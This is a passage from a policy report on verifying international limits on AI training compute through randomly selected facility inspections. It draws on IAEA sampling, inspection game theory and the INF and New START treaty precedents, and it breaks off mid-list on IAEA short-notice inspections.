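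Some evidence outlasts the violation, and the IAEA accounts for how long it persists when calculating an event's selection probability. Suppose that traces of the forbidden run remain for six months after it ends and that every examination finds them. Inspectors then have 16 draws instead of ten in which to detect a ten-month violation in one facility, and the detection probability rises from 40% to 56%. For a one-month violation in ten facilities, they have seven draws, each with a 42% chance of success, so the detection probability rises to 98%. Persistent evidence makes using many facilities much riskier, because each one holds traces. However, most of these detections would come after the model was complete.

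### Sampling units inside a facility

The first formula also applies inside a facility, with units in place of facilities. Suppose inspectors examine 20 of the 100 units and ten of the units are violating. The chance that they examine at least one of the ten is

P = 1 − C(90, 20) ÷ C(100, 20) = 90.5%

Examining ten units instead would give 67%. If the operator used the whole facility for the forbidden run, examining one unit is enough, provided the examination works.

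The IAEA has two-stage sampling plans for items that come in groups, such as fuel assemblies in baskets. Grouping also matters a great deal when inspecting data centres. Suppose a violator uses 1,000 units, a tenth of all the hardware, for one month. It could use every unit in ten facilities or ten units in each of the 100 facilities. If inspectors visit five facilities and examine one unit in each, they catch the first plan 42% of the time and the second 41%.

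If inspectors examine 20 units per facility, they catch the second plan more than 99.99% of the time, because every facility they visit contains violating units. They still catch the first plan only 42% of the time, because they have to visit one of the ten full facilities to find a violation, and the first unit they examine there is enough to reveal it. When a violator fills facilities completely, inspectors therefore cannot compensate for too few visits by examining more units at each facility.

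Examining more units makes it harder to use a small part of many facilities. It also helps if an operator has cleared the evidence from most units but missed a few. If ten units still hold evidence, examining 20 units instead of ten raises the chance of finding some from 67% to 90.5%.

Inspectors could avoid the grouping problem by drawing 100 units directly from the list of 10,000. They would then catch either plan more than 99.99% of the time. But the selected units would be spread over about 63 facilities, and inspectors would have to enter and freeze all of them in one month.

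### Giving larger facilities a higher chance

Real data centres vary greatly in size, so giving each one the same chance of inspection would favour a violator with a large one. Suppose the million accelerators are split between ten large facilities of 50,000 each and 100 small ones of 5,000 each. The forbidden run would take about two months in a large facility and 20 months in a small one. If inspectors still make five visits a month and choose among all 110 facilities with equal probability, they catch a run in a large facility only 9% of the time, compared with 61% in a small one.

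The remedy is to make each facility's chance of selection proportional to its computing capacity. A large facility then has a 25% chance of a visit each month, and a small one has a 2.5% chance.

| Method of selection | Run in one large facility | Run in one small facility |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chances | 9% | 61% |
| Weighted by capacity | 44% | 40% |

The two results are now close because a facility with ten times the capacity finishes the run in a tenth of the time but is ten times as likely to be visited. In effect, inspectors pick accelerators at random and visit the buildings that contain them.

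One way to do this is to put the facilities in a random order each month and number their accelerators from one to a million. The governments' shared random number determines a starting point between one and 200,000, and inspectors visit the facilities that contain that accelerator and every 200,000th accelerator after it. This always produces five visits. A facility with 50,000 accelerators has exactly a 25% chance of being visited.

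Nuclear inspection offers a precedent for weighting. The IAEA's formula assumes that all items in a group contain the same amount of material, but Jaech and Donoho (1989), in *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous*, note that this is generally wrong to some extent. They examine how unequal weights affect detection and how inspectors could adjust their samples. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA’s inspection sampling plans* also analyzes the problem statistically. When the amount per item varies, so does the number of items a state must empty to get its target amount of material, and so does the sample size inspectors need.

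The IAEA's 1982 manual treats the allocation of samples across groups of items as a game. The diverter chooses which items to falsify to minimize the chance of detection, and the inspector allocates a limited number of samples to counter the diverter's best choice. The solution is to allocate samples in proportion to the amount of material in each group, not the number of items. In the fuel plant example, 12,000 containers of 20 kg and 47,760 containers of 5 kg hold almost the same amount of uranium, so the first group gets 479 samples and the second gets 477, even though the second has about four times as many containers.

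The manual also shows that someone diverting material gains nothing by taking a little from each group. In three examples, the 1,500 kg came from several groups in different proportions. Inspectors had a fairly high chance of missing the loss in any single group, but their chance of missing it in all of them was 4.3% to 4.9%, below the planned 5%. The same reasoning applies to a violator who spreads a training run across large and small data centres.

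Weighting inspections by capacity requires accurate capacity figures. An operator that declares 5,000 accelerators but has 50,000 would cut its chance of a visit by a factor of ten, so inspectors have to count the hardware when they visit. Capacity should be measured in useful computing speed rather than number of accelerators, since one newer accelerator may do the work of several H100s. Small facilities would be visited once every 40 months on average, so the parties may want to set a minimum rate for them.

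### Shavit's calculation for individual chips

Shavit calculated how many chips an inspecting government would have to sample to enforce rules on training. In his design, chips occasionally record a fingerprint, called a snapshot, of the model weights in their memory, and inspectors check the snapshots on a random sample of chips. Finding one chip with a snapshot from a forbidden run is enough to expose the run.

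With r for the number of snapshots a chip records per day, the number of chips to sample in each monitoring period is

s = [log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − (H ÷ (aTC)) × (1 − e^(−r × T_m)))] × (T_m ÷ T)

Here p is the desired detection probability, H the size of the run in FLOP, a the FLOP one chip performs per day, and C the total number of chips. The run lasts T days and the monitoring period T_m days. The formula combines these as follows:

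1. H ÷ (aT) is the number of chips needed to complete the run in T days. Dividing by C gives the chance that a randomly chosen chip took part.
2. The term 1 − e^(−r × T_m) is the chance that such a chip recorded at least one snapshot during a monitoring period. At 0.1 snapshots a day over 30 days, this is 95%.
3. Multiplying the two gives the chance that one sampled chip exposes the run. The ratio of logarithms is the number of samples needed to reach probability p.
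4. T_m ÷ T divides these samples among the monitoring periods of the run.

The table gives some of Shavit's results, which assume a 90% detection probability, a 30-day monitoring period, and chips that are as fast as an H100 and run at full speed during training. The Chinchilla rows are projections for larger versions of the Chinchilla language model.

| Training run | Size (FLOP) | Samples a year from 100,000 chips | Samples a year from 10 million chips |
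|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10^23 | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
| Chinchilla-280B | 9.9 × 10^24 | 771 | 77,200 |
| Chinchilla-1T | 1.27 × 10^26 | 60 | 6,020 |
| Chinchilla-10T | 1.3 × 10^28 | – | 58 |

The last run would need about 412,000 H100s for a year, so an owner of 100,000 could not complete it in that time. For a run of a given size, the number of samples is roughly proportional to the number of chips. (The printed figures follow an approximation for runs that use a small share of the chips. The full formula gives somewhat fewer samples when the share is large.)

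A country's actual stock of chips may lie between the two columns. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, has tallied allegations, largely unproven, that chips were diverted or went missing up to the end of 2025. They total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI says this equals a quarter of the computing power that China is estimated to have imported legally or made itself, which implies a legal and domestic stock of about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. The million accelerators in the reference case are therefore realistic for one large country.

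Shavit's guarantee applies only to runs at least twice as large as the limit. A snapshot from the first H FLOP of a run does not prove a violation, because the operator could have stopped there legally. He suggests setting the sampling target below the limit if inspectors want to catch a run before it breaks the rule. The facility calculation avoids this problem only because it treats an undeclared run as a violation from the first day.

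The two methods give similar answers for the reference case. With a million chips, a run of 10^26 FLOP and 40% utilization, Shavit's formula requires about 306 chip samples a year, or 25 a month. The 25 chips sampled each month would be in about 22 facilities, close to the 20 visits a month that the facility formula requires. When an operator has filled a facility with one forbidden run, inspectors learn about as much from one chip as from the whole building.

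Sampling chips, though, has the practical advantage that inspectors might not have to enter the data centres. Shavit suggests that operators could send the selected chips to a neutral site instead. Avellar and Grunewald propose a similar measure for export controls, which would require owners to return certain chips at short notice. They rate its effectiveness as high but class it as novel, meaning that nobody yet uses it to verify export controls.

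Shavit also tested whether a violator could avoid detection by using fewer chips for longer. The chance of selecting any one chip in a given month stays the same, but the run goes through more rounds of sampling. For runs up to 100 times as long, the detection probability fell by less than 5%. Using more chips for a shorter time could only make detection more likely. The facility-month calculation leads to the same conclusion for whole data centres.

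Several companies could still each contribute a small part of their chips to a shared run. A government could force its companies to do this, and an inspector who audited only one of them would probably miss it. Shavit proposes treating all owners as one and sampling from their combined stock of chips. Under the freeze design, inspectors would therefore sample from all of a country's facilities together instead of company by company.

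Shavit estimates that catching runs of about 10^25 FLOP worldwide would take about 232,000 samples a year. This assumes ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and the same 90% probability of detection within 30 days. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, the work would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. Inspectors would need more samples as chips became faster and better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation. Shavit expects the largest runs to remain detectable with few samples, because frontier developers will also keep increasing the computation they use.

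## How a violator would respond to random selection

The detection probabilities so far are for a violator that follows a fixed plan, such as using one facility for ten months. A real violator would study the inspection rules and then choose whatever suits it best, which may be to comply. Its choice depends on what it expects to gain and lose, and on whether it has an option that random selection does not cover.

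### The inspection game

Game theorists call this kind of contest an inspection game. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2018) defines it as a mathematical model in which an inspectorate checks that an operator keeps to agreed rules, which the operator may have an interest in breaking. The inspectorate usually has the resources to check only part of what the operator does. It chooses where and when to look, and the operator chooses whether, where and when to cheat.

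Research on this subject began with arms control. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) considers an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as weapons on an assembly line or tremors that might come from a nuclear test. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) explains that the inspector has to spread a few inspections over a larger number of periods. The operator can count the visits, so it always knows how many are left.

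Suppose there are two months and inspectors may visit a facility in only one of them. The operator gains 1 if it cheats undetected, loses 1 if inspectors catch it, and gets 0 if it complies. If inspectors always came in the first month, the operator would wait and cheat in the second. If they always saved their visit for the second month, it would cheat in the first. They therefore have to leave the timing to chance. Let p be the probability that they come in the first month:

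- Cheating in the first month pays (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p on average.
- Waiting pays p on average. With probability p the inspectors have used up their visit and the operator can cheat safely in the second month. Otherwise it complies and gets 0.

The operator would choose whichever option had the higher expected gain, so inspectors do best to make the two equal. Setting 1 − 2p = p gives p = 1/3, and the operator expects to gain 1/3 from either option.

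The operator has to randomise for the same reason. If it always cheated in the first month, inspectors would always come then, and if it always waited, they would save their visit for later. In this example, its best strategy is to cheat in the first month with probability 1/3.

Von Stengel gives a general solution. With n months, m inspections and a penalty of b times the gain, an operator that wants to cheat once can expect the following share of the gain:

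w = C(n − 1, m) ÷ [C(n, 0) × b^m + C(n, 1) × b^(m − 1) + ... + C(n, m)]

With b = 1, this is 1/3 for two months and one inspection, and 462 ÷ 2,510, or about 0.18, for twelve months and six inspections. The result is positive whenever there are fewer inspections than months, so a fixed number of visible inspections never completely removes the incentive to cheat.

Suppose instead that inspectors toss a coin each month to decide whether to visit. They still make one visit in two months on average, but an operator that cheats in either month has a 50% chance of being caught and expects to gain nothing. Waiting does not help, because a visit in the first month does not change the chance of one in the second. The monthly draws in the reference case are also independent of each other. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could similarly set an overall frequency of inspections, using a public randomisation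 device, instead of a fixed number.

In Dresher's game each side's gain is the other's loss, so inspectors benefit from catching a violation. In 1966, Michael Maschler instead assumed that both sides prefer compliance to a caught violation, since a caught violation means that inspections failed to prevent one. He also let the inspector announce its probabilities in advance and commit to them, which game theorists call inspector leadership. The operator then no longer cheats while inspections remain and cheats only after they run out. In the two-month example, it still expects to gain 1/3, but it complies in the first month and cheats in the second only if the inspectors visited in the first.

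Inspector leadership requires inspectors to be firmly committed to the agreed inspection rate. If they expected compliance, they would be tempted to skip inspections, which would give the operator a reason to cheat. The commit-and-reveal draw would help because both governments could see whether inspections were taking place at that rate.

Later researchers applied the idea much more widely. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys uses in accounting, insurance and environmental surveillance, and treats inspection as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing. According to *Inspection games in arms control*, research in that field after 1985 concentrated on agreements about intermediate-range missiles, conventional forces in Europe and chemical weapons, and on perceived failures of nuclear safeguards in Iraq and North Korea.

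Von Stengel's model allows for a series of violations with different rewards, such as thefts of nuclear material in which the last theft provides enough for a bomb. An illegal training run is similar because most of its value comes at the end. In his model, inspectors can use the same strategy regardless of how far the violator has progressed, but only if the penalty for each step is proportional to its reward. A treaty would more likely punish an illegal run as heavily in its second month as in its ninth. A constant inspection rate avoids this problem because inspectors have no strategy to adjust.

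### How large the penalty has to be

Inspection deters through the threat of detection and the reprisals that would follow, as Finkelstein (1962), in *Arms Inspection*, put it. The two can partly replace each other. Let P be the detection probability, G the gain from undetected cheating and L the loss if inspectors catch the violator, and let complying pay 0. Cheating then pays on average

(1 − P) × G − P × L

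Cheating does not pay if this is negative, which means that P × L is greater than (1 − P) × G. Adding P × G to both sides gives P × (G + L) > G, and therefore

P > G ÷ (G + L)

The condition is equivalent to L ÷ G > (1 − P) ÷ P, which shows how large the loss must be relative to the gain. The loss must exceed 1.5 times the gain if the detection probability is 40%, but only one ninth of the gain if it is 90%. The table applies the condition to a run that uses one facility of the reference case for ten months.

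| Facilities drawn per month | Detection probability | Loss must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18% | 4.5 × gain |
| 5 | 40% | 1.5 × gain |
| 10 | 65% | 0.54 × gain |
| 20 | 89% | 0.12 × gain |
| 30 | 97% | 0.03 × gain |

Increasing visits from five to 20 a month slightly more than doubles the probability of detection, but it cuts the penalty needed to deter a violation by a factor of about twelve.

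A violator's decision depends on how likely it thinks it is to be caught. A government that thinks it can fool inspectors in half of all examinations would put its risk of detection at 22% instead of 40%, and the loss would then have to exceed 3.5 times the gain to deter it. Inspectors can publish their inspection rate, but they may find it harder to convince a violator that their examinations work, especially if they want to keep some methods secret.

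The formula also assumes that a violator loses its gain when caught, which may not be true of AI because model weights are easy to copy. If the violator keeps the full gain even when caught, the average net gain from cheating is G − P × L, so the loss has to exceed G ÷ P to deter it. That is 2.5 times the gain at a detection probability of 40% and 1.1 times at 90%. The loss needed in practice probably lies between the results of the two formulas, since a violator caught in the second month of a run would have little worth copying.

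Finally, complying may not pay 0. Suppose a government suspects that its rival is cheating and expects compliance to cost it C. The condition becomes

P > (G + C) ÷ (G + L)

If the loss from being caught is 1.5 times the gain and C is half the gain, the detection probability needed for deterrence rises from 40% to 60%. Mistrust therefore makes an agreement harder to enforce. A government that values the agreement is easier to deter, because it would also lose the agreement if inspectors caught it.

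### Whether any penalty can match the gain

The condition is useful only if other governments can impose a large enough loss. Ikle (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, distinguished four consequences of a detected violation: world opinion's reaction, the injured country's political reaction, military measures that restore the situation that would have existed without an agreement, and measures that go further.

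Restoration alone is a weak deterrent. If the injured country only resumes training, the violator is roughly where it would have been without a treaty. Its loss may then be close to zero, and if L = 0, the formula requires a detection probability of 100%. Meaningful deterrence has to come from the other consequences, such as trade sanctions or an embargo on chips. The United States already withholds its most advanced chips from China, so the United States has less left to threaten.

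The gain from a violation could be very large. In a paper on AI and international security, OpenAI lists capability thresholds that "flip deterrence dynamics" among the characteristics of AI most likely to matter. It gives a hypothetical example in which AI makes undersea sensing technology progress ten times faster by 2030, producing capabilities by 2040 that would otherwise have been expected much later. A country that could track its rival's missile submarines might fear nuclear retaliation less. A successful violation could therefore increase the violator's gain and weaken the other side's ability to punish it.

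If the gain were ten times the largest possible loss, the detection probability would have to exceed 91%, which takes 22 visits a month in the reference case. If the gain were 100 times the loss, the probability would have to reach 99%, which takes 37 visits a month. Even these visit counts assume that examinations never fail.

Penalties therefore seem unlikely to deter a government that is sure of gaining a decisive and lasting advantage, but few governments could be sure of that. A training run may fail or produce a model only slightly better than the legal ones, and rivals may catch up before the violator has turned the model into military or economic power. OpenAI also says that the speed at which advantages erode varies with how the technology spreads. These possibilities all reduce the expected gain, which is the figure used in the formula.

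Early detection deprives the violator of the finished model while other countries can still punish it. But with five visits a month, inspectors would seldom detect a violation early enough. Random inspection at that rate might deter a government that hopes for a modest lead, if the penalties are severe. It would probably not deter one that considers the training run decisive, and such a government might also consider an open breakout, which no inspection rate can prevent.

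### Waiting until a facility has had its turn

If inspectors replaced the random draw with a fixed rotation, perhaps to treat all operators equally, a violator who started the forbidden run just after a visit would have no chance of being caught. With five visits a month to 100 facilities, the operator would know that nobody was coming back for 20 months, and the run takes less than ten.

Putting the facilities in a random order for each 20-month cycle is only a partial improvement. Inspectors would visit half of them in the first ten months, and those facilities would then have at least ten months without any risk of another visit. The same problem arises in Dresher's game, where the operator waits until the inspections run out.

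The parties can solve this by returning every facility to the list after each draw, as the reference case does. An operator inspected in March then still has a 5% chance of being inspected in April. However, coverage is uneven. After 20 months, inspectors would on average have missed about 36 of the 100 facilities and visited about 26 at least twice. If the parties also want the hardware at every facility counted once in 20 months, they need another five visits a month, although these could be scheduled and involve no freeze.

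Operators would probably object to repeated visits and ask for an upper limit. In the reference case, about 12 facilities would have two or more visits in a year, and about two would have three or more. A limit of two visits a year would therefore spare very few operators, and an operator that had received its second visit by the end of February would know that it faced no more visits for ten months. The parties could instead pay compensation for repeated freezes, which would not give any operator a safe period.

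The same problem affects any annual quota of challenge inspections, such as the limit of 20 in MIRI's draft treaty. A violator could wait until its rival had used most of them, or provoke it into wasting some on harmless sites. The rival would want to save some for the end of the year, even if it had good reasons to use them earlier.

### Spreading the work over small sites

A violator might expect to be safer if it divided a forbidden run among many small data centres. As long as all of them are on the list, this hardly helps. Suppose the reference case's million accelerators stand in 1,000 sites of 1,000 each, and inspectors still make only five visits a month. Each site then has a 0.5% chance of a visit, but the run needs ten sites for ten months, or 100 site-months. The detection probability is

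1 − 0.995^100 = 39%

This is almost the same as the 40% for one large facility. If inspectors kept the inspection rate at 5%, they would need 50 visits a month but would catch the run more than 99% of the time.

A violator would have reason to use small sites if the treaty exempted them. If operators only had to declare sites with at least 1,000 accelerators, eleven sites with 900 each could complete the forbidden run in under ten months, and the random draw could not select any of them. The remedy is a lower threshold. MIRI's draft sets the lowest, allowing only 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. A violator would need about 625 collections of that size to match one facility of the reference case.

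The drawback is a much longer list, which would include many universities, hospitals and small companies that have nothing to do with frontier AI. Governments would have to register them and keep the register current. There is also a case for leaving small users alone. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from RAND, an American research institute, covers only uses of thousands of AI chips for several months, so that rules on frontier development do not intrude on smaller activities.

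Using more sites also means that more people could report the violation. Baker and colleagues point out that the usefulness of whistleblower programmes depends on the number and loyalty of a violator's accomplices. Suppose, for illustration, that each site has a 1% chance per month of someone reporting the violation. Over ten months, the risk is about 10% with one site and 63% with ten. Using small sites to avoid inspectors may therefore make a violator more likely to be reported by its own staff.

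Splitting a run can also make each part look legal. If ten sites each do a tenth of the work, no site exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and each operator can claim to be running a separate, permitted project. Inspectors at one site need a way to tell whether its work is part of a larger run. The treaty could require operators to declare smaller runs too, and let inspectors compare what they find at different sites. These comparisons would reveal more about each developer's work. They would also cause some false alarms, because honest developers often start from the same published model and so would have similar weights.

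### Computing outside the declaration

A random draw can never select a facility that is missing from the list of declared sites, however high the inspection rate. A long series of clean inspections would not show that the list was complete either, because inspectors would get the same results whether or not there was a hidden facility. They might find indirect evidence of one if the chips at the declared sites did not match the sales records, but that evidence would come from the records rather than the draw.

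Dresher warned early on that a party might tamper with the population from which inspectors draw their samples. Louis Sohn, a Harvard law professor, had a similar worry about nuclear weapons made before an agreement. Inspectors could control future production, he said in The Harvard Crimson's *U.N. Police Force With Atom Power Favored by Sohn* (1955), but "you can't inspect the past". He proposed a United Nations police force with enough atomic weapons to counterbalance any that the big powers might have hidden. An AI treaty would face the same difficulty with chips that a party bought and hid before signing.

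A violator will choose the route with the lowest risk of being caught, so the system deters only as well as its weakest part. Suppose that inspectors have a 90% chance of catching a run at a declared facility, but other governments have only a 20% chance of finding a hidden one. To deter the violator, the loss then has to exceed four times the gain, whereas it would only have to exceed one ninth of the gain if declared facilities were the only option. Additional visits to declared facilities would only persuade more violators to hide. Governments should therefore divide their resources so that the risk is about the same on every route.

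Baker and colleagues therefore treat it as a separate task to find undeclared computing, including hidden data centres and large, decentralised collections of chips. Their remedies include whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. None of these requires new technology, but their effectiveness is uncertain. Interviews may fail if accomplices can lie convincingly. Intelligence work is more adversarial, and other countries may find it hard to check claims that rest on secret sources. Governments could also abuse these powers, so the powers need safeguards.

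Intelligence agencies are likely to be much better at finding some kinds of hidden computing than others. According to the State Department's *Report of the Inspection Study Group*, a US interagency panel in 1962 thought that intelligence could probably check declarations of fixed missile launch sites, airfields and major warships, but it had less confidence in estimates of missiles and mobile launchers. A large data centre with its own power lines resembles a launch site, while a few thousand accelerators in an ordinary industrial building are more like the missiles. The panel also concluded that intelligence might not justify fewer inspections, though it could make the existing ones a stronger deterrent.

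The AI Futures Project estimates that in its Plan A scenario, China could have diverted between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power by the time the deal begins without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and does so competently, and that the United States carries out the scenario's policies equally well. The range is an 80% confidence interval, and the project says its team had differing intuitions and remains very uncertain.

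The top of that range, 14,000 accelerators, is close to the 1.5% hidden share considered earlier, with which a violator in the reference case would complete the forbidden run in just over six months. At the bottom, a violator would have 1,000 accelerators and would need about eight years. A treaty could probably survive 1,000 hidden accelerators but not 14,000, so the range is too wide to determine whether hidden computing would defeat an agreement.

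The absolute numbers in Plan A are much larger, because the scenario assumes the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. The central estimate for a secret project is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before accounting for the chance of detection, and one branch of the scenario assumes about 500,000. At 40% utilisation, 500,000 H100-equivalents would complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about six days.

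The AI Futures Project nevertheless expects such a project to advance slowly, because legal AI research in that branch has about 200 times as much computing power. That argument would not apply to an agreement with a fixed cap on the size of training runs. If no legal run could exceed 10^26 FLOP, a hidden project could overtake every legal model within a week. A fixed cap therefore becomes more vulnerable to hidden chips as the world's stock of chips grows, even if the hidden share stays the same.

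### Drawing areas instead of facilities

Inspectors could also select part of a country and search all of it, which might reveal undeclared facilities. Sohn proposed a scheme of this kind for disarmament, usually called zonal inspection. As The Harvard Crimson's *Sohn Discusses Arms Control* describes it, each country would distribute its arms equally among ten territories, and the other country would then choose one for complete disarmament under full control. Although the choice would not be random, the country being disarmed could not know it in advance.

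Sohn wanted to reconcile the Soviet and American positions. The Soviet Union insisted that inspection should increase only in proportion to disarmament, so that a 10% cut in arms would allow 10% more inspection. The United States wanted to know that no weapons remained outside the agreement. With zones, inspectors would see everything in a tenth of the country and nothing in the rest.

The United States put a similar arrangement into the outline of a disarmament treaty that it presented in Geneva in April 1962, published as the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Blueprint for the Peace Race* (1962). It offered the arrangement as one example of how inspection could work:

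1. Each party divides its territory into zones and declares the total arms and forces in each, but not their exact locations.
2. Other parties choose which zone inspectors will visit.
3. The host then declares the exact locations in that zone.
4. Inspectors search it from the air and on the ground, with measures to prevent undeclared movements in or out.
5. The zone stays open to further inspection while inspectors move on to others.

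Keeping inspected zones open to inspectors prevents a party from later moving forbidden weapons into them. But inspectors then have more territory to watch after every selection, until they cover the whole country.

In the reference case, a violator has hidden a facility in one of ten zones, and the governments draw one zone at random to search each month. The chance that they draw the right zone at least once in ten months is 65%. If a search of that zone finds the facility only half the time, the chance of finding it in ten months falls to 40%, which is also the detection probability for a declared facility with five visits a month.

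But the searches would be enormous. A tenth of China is about 960,000 square kilometres, more than France and Germany together. According to the foreword to Finkelstein's study, inspections thorough enough to rule out hidden stockpiles would be a far-reaching invasion of sovereignty. Finkelstein doubted that even an open society like the United States would easily accept inspections that might expose commercial secrets. A search for accelerators would take foreign inspectors into factories, warehouses and military bases unconnected with AI. Smaller zones would make each search easier but reduce the chance of drawing the one where accelerators are hidden.

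The American panel of 1962 called zonal inspection "itself a form of sampling" and said that most of the inspectors would have to watch transport at the zone's borders to stop the host from moving weapons out. The panel considered it impractical to watch every zone's borders at once, because that would take too many people, so it suggested guarding only the selected zone. Banning traffic out of that zone for even a few hours, with checks from the air, would help until the inspectors were in place. The panel also warned that a host might draw the boundaries to its own advantage. Random selection would remove some of this advantage, because the host could not steer inspectors towards a particular zone, but the host could still put a hidden facility in the zone that was hardest to search.

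Closing the roads would be less effective against illegal computing than against missiles. Guards can stop a truck full of accelerators, but an operator can send a copy of the weights to another zone over a network and continue the run on chips already there. Inspectors would also have to restrict data traffic out of the zone, which would disrupt every business in it. Even then, a violator that had already stored copies elsewhere would lose only the hardware in the selected zone and the work since the last copy.

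## Short notice and movement bans in nuclear inspections

Zonal inspection remained a proposal, but in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to short-notice inspections of each other's declared missile sites. Once inspectors had named a site, the host could no longer remove missiles from it. The IAEA also conducts surprise inspections at civilian nuclear plants. These inspections are the closest precedents for a random draw followed by a freeze, although none required a site to stop work.

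### From the airport to the missile base

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It provided for a full count before any surprise visits (Reagan Library, 1987). Between 30 and 90 days after the treaty took effect, each side could visit almost all of the other's declared sites and check the missiles there against the other's list.

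Each side could then carry out up to 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, a total of 185 over 13 years. The inspecting side chose the sites from the list, and the treaty did not require it to choose at random.

The table follows one such visit. Most of the deadlines come from the treaty's inspection protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists has put online.

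| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Notice that a team is coming, without naming the site | At least 16 hours before it lands |
| Team leader names the site | 4 to 24 hours after landing |
| Host bans the removal of missiles and related equipment | Within 1 hour of the naming |
| Team reaches the site | Within 9 hours of the naming |
| Briefing at the site | Up to 1 hour |
| Inspection | Up to 24 hours, plus 8 by agreement |
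| Joint report | Within 4 hours of the end |

The movement ban covered missiles, missile stages, launchers and support equipment. When the team arrived, it could guard the exits itself and search any departing vehicle large enough to carry such an item. The treaty also listed the areas where missiles were allowed, so a launcher that slipped out of a base during the first hour had few places it could legally go.

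Inspectors could search only spaces large enough to hold a missile or other listed item, and they could view and measure missiles only from the outside. The host took any photographs the inspectors wanted. The protocol forbade inspectors to interfere directly with work at the site.

The first notice would be the weakest part of this timetable for a data centre. The inspection team landed at least 16 hours after the notice and waited at least four more before naming a site, so the host had at least 20 hours to prepare all its sites. Satellites, which the treaty forbade either side to obstruct, might detect missiles leaving several bases at once, but they cannot detect a pause in a training run. If a violator in the reference case faced five inspections a month and paused its run for a full day before each one, it would lose about a sixth of its computing time. The run would then take about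 350 days instead of 290, a short delay if pausing is enough to hide the run.

Governments could avoid giving this warning by keeping inspection teams in the host country permanently. The United States and the Soviet Union did this at two missile factories under the INF Treaty. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) describes how thirty American inspectors lived beside a factory in Votkinsk, Russia, for 13 years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

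The treaty also required each side to hold some equipment still on request, without a visit from inspectors. For up to three years, each side could ask the other six times a year to display the long-range mobile missiles at one base. Within six hours of the request, the host had to open the roofs of the launcher shelters and move the missiles into the open, where satellites could see them. The missiles had to stay there until 12 hours after the request. This is probably the nearest treaty precedent for a freeze that begins with a message, though the missiles only had to stay still for about six hours.

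### New START

The New START treaty between the United States and Russia took effect in 2011. It limited each side to 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers and to 1,550 deployed warheads, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*. Each side could make 18 inspections a year. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2017) explains that up to ten were Type One inspections, made at short notice at bases with deployed weapons. The other eight, called Type Two, mainly concerned missiles and launchers that were not deployed.

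The inspecting side chose the base and, at a missile base, the one missile whose warheads it wanted to count. The choice did not have to be random, so inspectors could use information from their intelligence services. According to the Federation of American Scientists, an earlier treaty, START I, also allowed inspections after exercises in which mobile missiles left their bases. The inspecting side could then visit up to 40% of the bases involved, "selected at random". Since it made the selection itself, the phrase probably meant that it could choose freely.

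Ten missiles a year is a small sample. If inspectors picked ten missiles at random from a force of 700 and a tenth of the force carried extra warheads, they would have a 65% chance of finding at least one overloaded missile. If only seven missiles were overloaded, the chance would be about 10%. Seven overloaded missiles would hardly change the balance between two large nuclear forces, but inspectors who missed one data centre in the reference case could miss the entire forbidden run.

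The detailed rules for New START inspections are in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Annex on Inspection Activities*, a copy of the official text. The team leader had to name the site within four hours of landing, whereas under the INF Treaty the leader had to wait at least four hours. The host then imposed "pre-inspection restrictions", which fixed the inventory that inspectors would check. Every missile had a unique identifier, and inspectors could read the identifiers of all non-deployed missiles at the site when the restrictions began. Each side also had to notify the other when it moved missiles, launchers or bombers, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*, so an unexpected identifier would need an explanation.

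Some bases consisted of separate areas joined by roads. The restrictions did not apply to containers and vehicles on those roads until they entered the area under inspection. A similar gap could exist where two data centre buildings exchange data over a network, so the parties would have to decide whether a freeze at one building also stops its traffic with the other.

A numerical test settled one type of dispute. If the host claimed that an object on the front of a missile was not a nuclear warhead, it could measure the neutrons coming from the object and compare them with background radiation. For an average background count of B, the object passed if its own average count was no higher than

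B + 4 × √B

With a background of 400 counts, the limit was 480. Chance variation would push a harmless object over the limit about once in 30,000 tests. The host could therefore prove its claim without letting inspectors take the object apart, and both sides knew in advance which results would pass.

New START no longer gives either side a right to inspect. The United States and Russia stopped inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. On 8 August 2022 Russia temporarily exempted its sites from inspection, relying on a clause that allowed this "in exceptional cases", according to DFNC's *Temporary Measures*. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. The treaty expired in February 2026, after the parties had used the only five-year extension it permitted. The United States had left the INF Treaty in 2019.

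If a treaty on AI training lets a host country exempt facilities from inspection, it should limit how many can be exempt at once and for how long. Otherwise, the host could end all inspections in the country with a single letter.

### Surprise at nuclear fuel plants

The IAEA gives notice of most inspections. Its standard safeguards agreement, which dates from the early 1970s, requires at least a week's notice for a routine inspection of a plant that handles only low-enriched uranium. For plutonium and more highly enriched uranium, the minimum is 24 hours. The agreement also lets the agency make some routine inspections without notice, on the principle of random sampling.

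The IAEA uses short-notice random inspections at plants that make reactor fuel from low-enriched uranium. Material enters and leaves these plants all year, so inspectors who came only on agreed dates would never see most of it. The method has four steps:

1. The operator regularly declares what it has received, produced and prepared for shipment. It sends these declarations to a "mailbox", such as a secure computer, where it cannot change them later.
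2. It keeps the declared items at the plant for an agreed number of days.
3. The agency picks inspection dates at random and gives only short notice.
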